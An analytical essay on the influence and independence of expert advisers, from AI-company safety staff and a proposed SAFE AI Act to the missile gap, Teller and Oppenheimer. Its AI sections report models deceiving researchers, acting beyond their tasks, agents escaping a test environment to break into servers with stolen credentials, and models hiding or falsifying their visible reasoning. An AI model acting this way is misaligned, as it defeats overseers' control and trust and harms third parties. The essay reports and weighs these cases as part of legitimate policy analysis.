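### Permanent ethics staff

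Interview studies describe ethics staff in technology companies as having good access to products but little power over them. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova et al., 2021) reports interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. It found that much of the work depended on individuals who had taken it up on their own initiative, and that companies often acted only after bad publicity or other outside pressure.

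The 25 people interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found it hard to get attention for ethics in companies that prioritised launching products. Managers wanted numbers, but harm the company had avoided was hard to count. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to hear about products early. Because no procedure obliged anyone to listen, employees took a personal risk each time they objected. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports that software engineers with money worries or insecure immigration status felt less able to object.

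The interviewees may have been more frustrated than their colleagues, and none of these studies compared their accounts with executives' records. The studies also predate current models, and many interviewees worked on issues such as bias in existing products. A researcher who tests whether a new model deceives its users can report a failure rate, which is harder for an executive to dismiss as opinion.

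Recent evidence is more limited. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires to ask 12 decision-makers how much power they had over their institutions' use of AI. Most felt able to bring about change, even in institutions as tradition-bound as a national senate. Change seemed easier after an outside shock, which fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window. But the paper describes only one person who designed responsible-AI systems for a company, and that person had a year's experience. An official working on AI policy declined to answer most of the questions for ethical, political and security reasons, so people in the most sensitive posts may be the least able to tell researchers about their work. Mackenzie and colleagues call their report preliminary, and people's own sense of their power is poor evidence of their influence.

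Even a public promise of resources may not protect a safety team. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Less than a year later both of the team's leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power. McNamara's analysts at the Pentagon kept their power as long as the budget procedure started from their drafts, but OpenAI's team had no comparable role in the company's product decisions.

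### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed the decision. According to Reuters, safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend.

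The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

This is fairly strong evidence of influence because OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and changed the plan after the tests. The launch would probably have gone ahead without the tests, or if staff had kept the results to themselves.

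Formal rules have probably strengthened the advisers' influence. Under a framework that OpenAI published in 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. A committee of the board can also delay a release. Setting a standard before the tests makes it awkward for an executive to argue afterwards that the results are good enough. But the company wrote the standard and can rewrite it, so the advisers' influence still depends on whether leaders are willing to follow it.

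OpenAI also had some commercial reasons to cancel the model. Customers don't want a model that uses their apps without permission. OpenAI also had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before the announcement. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The rules and the staff's findings best explain the cancellation, but OpenAI lost much less by cancelling than it would have with nothing else to offer. A model that fails while a competitor is ahead would be a better test of the rules.

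### METR and the three dismissals

OpenAI's best-known use of an outside evaluator came after a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment, an incident the company revealed in July 2026. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

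METR could see what OpenAI agreed to show it and tell the public what it found, but it could not stop a model. It relied on people inside the company to explain the systems, and its main technical contact was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. In early October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said an investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details of what each researcher had done.

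The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in a letter to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning visible to monitors. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and she says the IT department failed to remove her access when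 she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about new model designs to The Information, and point out that the leak damaged their work.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo as well as its public statement. The two accounts agree that the dispute was about sensitive information, but differ on whether the rules were clear and whether OpenAI applied them for the reason it gave.

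A confidentiality rule could explain all three dismissals. Any company has good reason to control what employees send outside, and OpenAI may hold evidence that it can't publish without exposing more secrets. The researchers' explanation is also possible, since METR's findings embarrassed the company and a limit on hard-to-monitor designs could have slowed its products. But Wang's account of the email doesn't involve an outside safety group, which makes a single commercial motive harder to establish. The most useful evidence would be the policies in force that summer and the dates OpenAI introduced them.

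Whatever the reason, the dismissals probably made other employees more cautious. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how its staff may work with outside safety groups, so that the limits are clear. The request is sensible on either account of the dismissals. Publishing rules that were already clear would take the company little effort, and if the rules were unclear, employees who want to keep their jobs will withhold information that evaluators need.

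### Doubts about the strongest models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew about the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

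Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, but they were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The story doesn't establish what share of the staff agrees with them. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about pacing the development of the most advanced AI, which is a better indication of how common the concern is.

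OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security. These replies are consistent with staff having some influence, but a company that had not yet decided would say the same, so it is too early to credit the outcome to advice, rules or commercial interest.

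The companies could also keep their strongest models for internal use and sell products based on them. This could be very profitable, and it could satisfy employees who object only to public release. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A safety team whose formal authority begins at release has no power over a model that the company never releases.

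Employees may also be losing some of their information advantage over outsiders. Researchers have relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models now show less of that reasoning and sometimes write a misleading version of it. If so, even an adviser with full access could miss a danger.

### Should a worried expert take the job?

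People worried about the risks of advanced AI have long disagreed about whether to work for the companies that build it. In 2022 the careers group 80,000 Hours asked people in the field whether someone who wants to reduce those risks should take a job that advances AI, and published their conflicting answers anonymously.

The first argument for joining a company is access. Someone outside the company could not have run the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and would have heard about the model only after its launch. Employees also have some collective power, because skilled researchers are hard to replace. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. That episode also shows a danger in relying on staff, who used this power to overturn a decision by the board that was supposed to put the company's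 mission first.

Supporters of joining add that the company will fill the post anyway, perhaps with someone who cares less. The size of this effect depends on the post. Suppose a worried applicant would object to a dangerous release with a probability of 0.9, and the person hired instead would object with a probability of 0.6. If an objection stops the release one time in five, the applicant's influence from taking the job is

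(0.9 − 0.6) × 0.2 = 0.06

If nobody has to answer the objection and it succeeds only one time in fifty, the influence falls to 0.006. These figures are invented, but they show why having a say in the decision matters more than having "safety" in the job title.

Opponents reply that the employee also makes the company better at building AI. Even safety research can do this. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements, partly as a step towards safer AI. The method later helped turn language models into useful products such as ChatGPT. Christiano has argued that the work did more good than harm, and that other researchers would have developed something similar before long.

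His second point is reasonable, but it applies to benefits as well as harms. If someone else would soon have done the same work, both the harm and the benefit of doing it are small. An applicant who expects to make a large difference to safety and almost none to capability needs to explain why a replacement would match her effect on capability but not on safety. One possible reason is that two engineers of equal skill may differ a great deal in what they are willing to report.

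The other objection is that a respected safety team makes a company look trustworthy. When lawmakers propose regulation, executives can point to the team whether or not they follow its advice. Employees who disagree may be unable to say so. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten to cancel the shares of former staff who criticised it.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes a similar argument about a whole company. Anthropic has long held that being among the leading developers would give it a say in Washington, which it could use to argue for adequate regulation. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged it much weaker than an existing bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model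 than it already was. He concluded that the company's business interests appeared to have won.

The draft shows that Anthropic had access but doesn't establish its motive, because a company might also circulate a weak bill if it thought nothing stronger could pass. Critics outside the company had some influence too. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would change the draft.

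The recent evidence for joining a technology company is strongest for people who run tests that the company has agreed to act on, and much weaker for people who hope to persuade executives from an ordinary research post. None of this evidence measures how much the same people added to the company's capabilities or respectability, so nobody can yet show that joining has done more good than harm overall.

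### Government evaluators inside companies

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would place advisers inside AI companies without making them company employees. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft in early December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs argues that no industry gets to police itself, and that AI companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, wants an outsider to check the companies' work.

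According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators would test models before a company deployed them, publicly or internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government's testing centre could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. The evaluators would still be advisers, but they would report to an official who could stop a release. A company's employee would have to go outside the company to reach such an official, and METR had none to tell.

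Two rival bills, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, rely on independent verification organisations instead. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has likewise told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Auditors' honesty can depend on who chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor. For a random group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. It is harder to measure whether an AI model is safe than how much a factory pollutes, but an auditor who wants to keep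 a client faces much the same temptation to report favourably.

Stationing officials on site also has a precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and normally moves them after seven years so that they don't become too close to the operator. AI evaluators would have a harder job, because a reactor's design is fixed and well understood, while a new model may behave in ways its developers did not expect. They would need help from employees, who may be reluctant if they aren't sure what they can say. They would also need skills for which the companies pay far more than the government does.

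The bill is not law, and Hashim and colleagues think its biggest problem is the delay before it would take effect. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. OpenAI took about two months to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, with a cancelled model in between.

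## Risks: faster races, false promises and loss of independence

The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside AI companies, where they would have far more influence than most outside experts, and influential advisers do more damage when they are wrong. Scientists and strategists have urged governments to race against rivals who were far behind, and have promised weapons that nobody could build. Others have lost their posts after giving careful advice, or have kept quiet to avoid losing them.

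### Races against rivals who were far behind

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in 2022 that well-meaning American advisers had twice pushed their country into a race it was running almost alone. Leo Szilard and his colleagues urged work on an atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but in June 1942 Germany decided against a large programme. In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg and other strategists at RAND tried to protect the United States from a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union had no such lead. Ellsberg concluded in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he and his colleagues had made the world less safe.

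Belfield suggests that the advisers may have brought the atomic bomb forward by ten years and the missiles by five. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, governments might have found it easier to agree on controls. Belfield's main concern is AI. He fears that experts will talk the United States into a crash programme because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that China already has one.

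The missile case is better documented. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground by 1959. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were mass-producing the missiles, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, compares the official forecast of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

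| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force's forecast | Intelligence agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

By August 1960 the disagreement had become so bitter that the next forecast carried 36 dissenting footnotes. The Air Force expected 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, the head of the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that each service expected the forecast to affect its share of the defence budget. A large Soviet threat would bring the Air Force more money, probably at the expense of the Army and Navy.

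Krishna and Morgan's model implies that a leader gains by hearing advisers with opposite biases, but this doesn't correct a mistake that all the advisers share. In this case, even the lowest forecast was more than twice the true figure, because both sides assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy its first missile widely. The missile was a clumsy weapon that crews couldn't keep fuelled for long, and the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational location.

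Belfield probably overstates how much the advisers changed. Eisenhower had given long-range missiles the highest priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and he rejected the Gaither committee's expensive plan for fallout shelters. The fear did have some effect, since Bird and Bird write that the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after the Soviet successes of 1957. But McNamara settled the size of the missile force after he knew the missile gap did not exist. The estimate of ten years for the atomic bomb also seems too long, because British scientists had independently worked out that it was feasible.

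### What the advisers could have checked

The advisers' defence is that they couldn't know what the rival was doing, and that waiting was dangerous too. Suppose the chance that a rival is really racing is *p*. Losing a real race would do harm *L*, and starting a needless one would do harm *H*. Urging haste makes sense if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or *L*/*H* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

If *p* is 0.2, racing is justified only if losing would be more than four times as bad as starting a needless race. Szilard, a physicist who had fled Berlin, could easily believe that Hitler having the only atomic bomb would be that bad, so his advice in 1939 was reasonable. If new evidence lowers *p* to 0.02, losing would have to be more than 49 times as bad. Advisers therefore need to reconsider such advice whenever the evidence changes.

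Some of that evidence was easy to collect. During the war Rudolf Peierls, one of the physicists behind the British bomb programme, went through German university lecture lists and found most physicists teaching their usual subjects in their usual places. In November 1944 an American team following the armies into Strasbourg found papers showing that the German project was far behind. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around then, after a British colleague told him there was no German bomb to deter. Hardly anyone else left. By then the scientists had been working towards a test for years, and the war with Japan continued.

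In August 1959 a panel of missile experts led by Laurence Hyland, an aerospace executive, also drew a sensible conclusion from ordinary evidence, the number of Soviet missile tests. It had expected 20 to 30 since its previous meeting but learned of only 15. A country in a great hurry would have tested more, so the panel judged the pace "deliberate". This persuaded the intelligence agencies to stop describing the Soviet effort as a crash programme, although their forecasts remained far too high.

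Bird and Bird describe the remaining difficulty as proving a negative, because only photographs of every possible site could show that there were no missiles. But even a partial search can reveal a good deal. Suppose the Soviet Union had 20 launch sites scattered at random, and clear photographs covered a fifth of the suitable land. The chance of missing all 20 would be

(1 − 0.2)²⁰ ≈ 0.012

Finding nothing would then have been strong evidence against a large force. The actual search was less informative because clouds hid some areas and analysts did not firmly identify one real site until 1962. Eisenhower also stopped spy flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months to avoid provoking Moscow. The satellites that began returning photographs in August 1960 covered far more ground, and by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

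Advisers who recommend a race can therefore say in advance what evidence they would expect to see if the rival were racing, and ask the government to look for it. For AI, Belfield suggests tracking computing power and watching for leading researchers who stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that the United States was working on an atomic bomb.

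### Teller and the X-ray laser

In the 1980s, the Livermore laboratory in California was developing a laser powered by a nuclear bomb. The explosion would send X-rays into thin rods around the bomb, and each rod would fire a beam at a Soviet missile just before the blast destroyed the rod. Edward Teller, who had helped found the laboratory, promoted the idea to some of the most senior people in Washington.

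*Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by the GAO, which investigates for Congress, compared Teller's letters with records at Livermore. In December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, that measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who directed nuclear weapons design at Livermore, drafted a correction to tell Keyworth that many questions about the physics were still open and that nobody had established a military use. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it, on the grounds that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller to be an optimist.

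A year later Teller went much further. He told Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control negotiator, that one laser "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down every land-based Soviet missile, if they all rose into its field of view. This version of the laser was mostly a theoretical calculation, and no one had tried it in a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted another letter, in which he called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred him not to send it, this time because it discussed money outside the normal budget process. Woodruff instead briefed Nitze in person for about two hours, but left him nothing in writing. He never got to see Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter from Teller.

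Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985. He later complained that Batzel had demoted him to an entry-level post and barred him from work that would make him visible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). An official of the University of California, which ran the laboratory, called the dispute "a valid difference of opinion". The university then promised to reinstate Woodruff in a suitable job, as the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data* reported.

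GAO found that Livermore's managers, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of the ones he objected to. In January 1984, Woodruff himself described two of the three disputed measurements as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. GAO did not decide who was right about the physics. Officials who had heard from Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood told an earlier investigator that they hadn't been misled, though most officials would be reluctant to admit it if they had been.

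These findings defend Teller's first letter fairly well but his claim about the desk-sized laser poorly. GAO did not search the laboratory's records for similar statements about shooting down the whole Soviet force, and Batzel told Congress in 1986 that no data supported the claim. If Batzel had let the programme's manager write to everyone who received Teller's letters, McFarlane would have had both opinions.

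Outside physicists gave their assessment in 1987 in *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and C. K. N. Patel of Bell Laboratories led the study for the American Physical Society. The group accepted that Livermore had demonstrated an X-ray laser but said that nobody had proved it could be militarily useful. For beam weapons in general, they estimated that an informed decision would require "a decade or more" of research, even in the best circumstances.

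The society's council approved the study in November 1983 and first hoped for a report by autumn 1985, but the government had to clear the text and publication took until April 1987. Supporters of the programme then found errors. One conclusion gave the power of chemical lasers as more than 200 kilowatts, when the true figure was more than 1 megawatt. Physics Today (1987) explained that the authors had originally used the right figure, but the missile defence office changed it during its secrecy review. The office later relented, but the authors forgot to correct the conclusion. Even with the right figure, chemical lasers still needed to be about 20 times as powerful.

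### How much Teller influenced Reagan

Reagan announced his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, in a speech on 23 March 1983. The letters and briefing that Woodruff complained about came after the speech, so their claims can't have caused the decision.

Teller had met Reagan in September 1982, but the national security adviser, William Clark, undercut him with sceptical questions, according to Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer*. McFarlane, then Clark's deputy, had more effect. He wanted a new approach to the Soviet Union and knew that Reagan disliked relying on the threat of retaliation. He worked with Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, who persuaded the other Joint Chiefs to brief the president on missile defence in February 1983. None of them objected when Watkins recommended a major research effort. The White House then turned the idea into policy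 without the usual review, and the secretaries of state and defence learned the details only in mid-March.

That July, Keyworth told the historian Richard Rhodes that neither Teller nor anyone else had driven the decision, which he traced to Reagan's own long-standing concerns (Rhodes, 1983, *George Keyworth*). Keyworth worked for Reagan and had some motive to credit him, but the sequence of events reported in Time supports his account. Teller's contribution was probably more gradual. Reagan had visited him at Livermore as early as 1967, and Teller sat on a task force that told the president in early 1983 that missile defence seemed feasible, according to Time's *Reagan for the Defense*.

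The X-ray laser had a smaller place in the programme than Teller wanted. In a June 1985 memo quoted in History News Network's *Rethinking Reagan* (2011), Keyworth wrote that the administration had not made the laser the centrepiece and had "deliberately kept this program out of SDI's limelight", because it was nuclear and could serve as a weapon of attack. White House staff also knew Teller's enthusiasm well. Cobb (1983), in *Teller-Poindexter Meeting*, mentioned Teller's "obsession with X-ray lasers" to a colleague a month before the first disputed letter. Staff seem to have discounted his advice much as the leader in Crawford and Sobel's model discounts advice from someone with a known bias.

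Teller's optimism had more effect on funding. The Los Angeles Times reported that promising accounts of the laser had helped Livermore win federal money. The laser never became a weapon, and SpaceNews, which calls it a major focus of Reagan's programme, dates its cancellation to July 1992.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

Woodruff lost a management post, but J. Robert Oppenheimer lost all access to secret work, and the advice he had given was part of the case against him. By late 1953 he was only an occasional consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission, now chaired by Lewis Strauss, his opponent in the dispute over the hydrogen bomb. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower cut him off from classified information, and Oppenheimer asked for a hearing instead of resigning.

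A board of three heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority cited his communist associates, his dealings with security officers and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, which it called "sufficiently disturbing". The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result by four to one, a day before his contract expired. It based its decision on his character and associations and said his opinions on the bomb had played no part.

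The government had a legitimate concern. During the war Oppenheimer had lied to security officers about an approach from a friend who was passing on a Soviet request for information. But the commission had known most of this when it cleared him in 1947. Since then he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, and Strauss had become head of the commission. The hearing was also unfair. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed what it heard to Strauss. The lawyers also could not see secret documents that the other side used. The physicist Isidor Rabi told the board that if the commission no longer wanted Oppenheimer's advice, it could simply stop asking for it.

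Nearly 500 scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest, and many physicists shunned Teller for testifying against Oppenheimer. The effect on later advice is harder to establish, because scientists who decide to keep quiet leave no record. Opposing a weapon didn't always end a career, since Rabi had also condemned the hydrogen bomb and still chaired the commission's General Advisory Committee until 1956. The hearing was probably most frightening for scientists who, like Oppenheimer, had left-wing friends or a past mistake on record.

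In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the 1954 decision because the commission had broken its own rules. She did not rule on whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance. He had been dead for 55 years, so the correction could not help him as an adviser. A better safeguard would be to have people with no stake in the policy dispute decide whether an adviser is trustworthy, and to let the adviser see the evidence.

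### David Sacks's investments

An adviser may also have money at stake. David Sacks became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a partner in his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. He sold some holdings, including shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and the firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to NPR reporting in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

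A criminal law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The White House gave Sacks waivers, which are supposed to explain why the public interest justifies an exception. Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous or objective analysis. Sacks replied that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. He also said that he had sold holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He called a New York Times investigation of his investments a bogus narrative, and the newspaper stood by its reporting.

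Sacks's reply about the cost is relevant but doesn't settle the matter, because someone can lose money on the shares he sells and still gain from policies that help the ones he keeps. But the critics haven't shown that his investments changed his advice. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, an idea he had shelved the first few times Sacks proposed it. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had also lobbied for it. Sacks may have wanted the order because of his holdings, or because he sincerely believed, as many investors do, that state laws would slow American companies down. Either motive would have led him to give the same advice. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposed the policy, told NPR that he was more worried about Sacks's judgement than his conflicts of interest.

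Disclosure is the usual safeguard, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar. Advisers with a better view of the jar suggested values, and some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those advisers exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose how they were paid, perhaps because they felt the estimators had fair warning. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their estimates were less accurate than without the disclosure.

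Trump presumably knew that Sacks was an investor, so disclosure mainly helps outsiders, who can ask for a second opinion or object. Selling the investments or staying out of certain decisions would do more to remove the conflict, but it would also mean losing some advisers who know the industry well.

### Silence to keep access

Advisers with no money at stake may still want to keep their positions. James Thomson, an Asia specialist who worked in the State Department and the White House under Kennedy and Johnson, described in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) how officials who doubted the war kept quiet in meetings so that they would still be effective on some later issue. He called this the "effectiveness trap". Those who did object could also lose their influence. Johnson is said to have greeted one doubter with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", and colleagues listened politely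 to the expected speech and then carried on as before.

Choosing one's battles is often sensible. An adviser who objects to everything soon has no influence on anything, and the abolition of the President's Science Advisory Committee shows that a president can remove a whole group of critics. But the reasoning can justify silence indefinitely. Suppose an objection has a 5 per cent chance of changing a decision and a 20 per cent chance of costing the adviser her seat. If she keeps the seat, she expects six more decisions of the same kind. Speaking now is worth 0.05 of a changed decision. The expected cost is

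0.2 × 6 × 0.05 = 0.06

So she stays quiet. If she still expects six more decisions the next time, she will stay quiet again. Her access looks valuable only because she is counting objections she will never make. An adviser can guard against this by deciding beforehand which decisions she would oppose even if it meant losing her job, and telling a colleague.

This is one way an adviser becomes captured, meaning that she comes to serve the host instead of the original purpose. It doesn't require bribes or threats, and it is hard to detect from outside because an adviser who agrees with her employer looks the same as one who has given up arguing.

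### Experts and public choices

Even a completely independent adviser can have too much influence for a democracy. If a physicist persuades a president to build a weapon, voters can remove only the president. The risk is greatest when experts present a choice about values as a technical finding.

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, proposed a way to keep the two apart in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He distinguished scientists who answer factual questions from "issue advocates", who argue for one policy, and "honest brokers", who set out the range of policies available. If a tornado is coming, everyone wants to survive, so a meteorologist's facts practically settle what to do. Facts alone cannot settle a debate about abortion, because people disagree about values. Pielke accepts open advocacy as a normal part of democracy but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists claim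 to report only the science while steering towards the policy they prefer.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, doubts that anyone can draw the line so neatly. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she examined the committees that advise American regulators on chemicals, medicines and pollution. She found that their work mixed scientific judgement with policy, and that deciding what counted as "science" was part of the contest over who had authority. In her account, good advice reaches a "serviceable truth" that is sound enough for scientists to accept and fair to the people who bear the risk. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha criticised the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering because the scientists there had decided which risks to discuss before the public had any say.

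Pielke's distinction is useful to an adviser writing a memo, even though Jasanoff is right that a list of options is never quite neutral, since somebody has to leave things off it. In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee estimated whether the hydrogen bomb would work and put its moral objections in separate annexes. Truman could therefore accept the estimate and reject the objections, which is roughly what he did. Teller's letter about the desk-sized laser gave Nitze no similar way to separate what had been measured from what Teller hoped.

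Britain's rules on embryo research show how experts can get a mandate. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, with lawyers and social workers as well as doctors and scientists, to consider human fertilisation and embryology. It recommended in 1984 that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Biology helped to explain that limit but couldn't determine it. Parliament made it law in 1990 after long debate. A voluntary licensing body covered some of the six-year gap, but a delay that long would be a serious problem for a technology that changes every few months.

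### What safeguards cost

Every safeguard makes an adviser a little less convenient to the leader or a little less willing to speak.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Cost in access | Cost in candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several advisers | One person's bias or mistake | Each gets less of the leader's time | Rivals may exaggerate to be heard |
| Published advice | Overselling and suppression | Leaders may ask fewer questions | Advisers may avoid tentative or embarrassing opinions |
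| Recorded dissent | False agreement | Leaders may stop inviting the dissenter | Some will not object if their names go on file |
| Fixed terms | Dismissal for unwelcome advice | Leaders can ignore an adviser they can't replace | Low, except for those who want another term |
| Disclosure of interests | Hidden bias | Some experts refuse the post | Advisers may feel free to exaggerate |

Consulting several advisers reduces candour the least, but it works only if they have different information as well as different interests. The armed services did not meet this condition in 1960. A president who reads 36 footnotes recording dissent learns that the experts disagree but not whom to believe, so each dissenter should also state the assumption in dispute and the evidence that would settle it.

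Fixed terms protected Oppenheimer for a while. His term on the General Advisory Committee ran until 1952, and he remained its chair for more than two years after Truman rejected its advice on the hydrogen bomb. The protection ended when he became a consultant on a short contract. Limits on service can also keep a favoured adviser from staying too long, but they are easy to get around. Special government employees such as Sacks may serve for only 130 days a year, and in September 2025 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) announced an inquiry by eight Democrats and independents into whether he had exceeded the limit. He gave up the post the following March but could still telephone the president in May.

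Publication has the best evidence both for and against it. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish full transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings, five years after each meeting. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members then became less willing to disagree openly with the chairman. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) also found more conformity among newer members, but those members came better prepared and had more influence on the discussion. Committee members made decisions as well as giving advice, and they couldn't easily lose their jobs. An adviser whom a president can dismiss at any time would probably become more cautious than they did.

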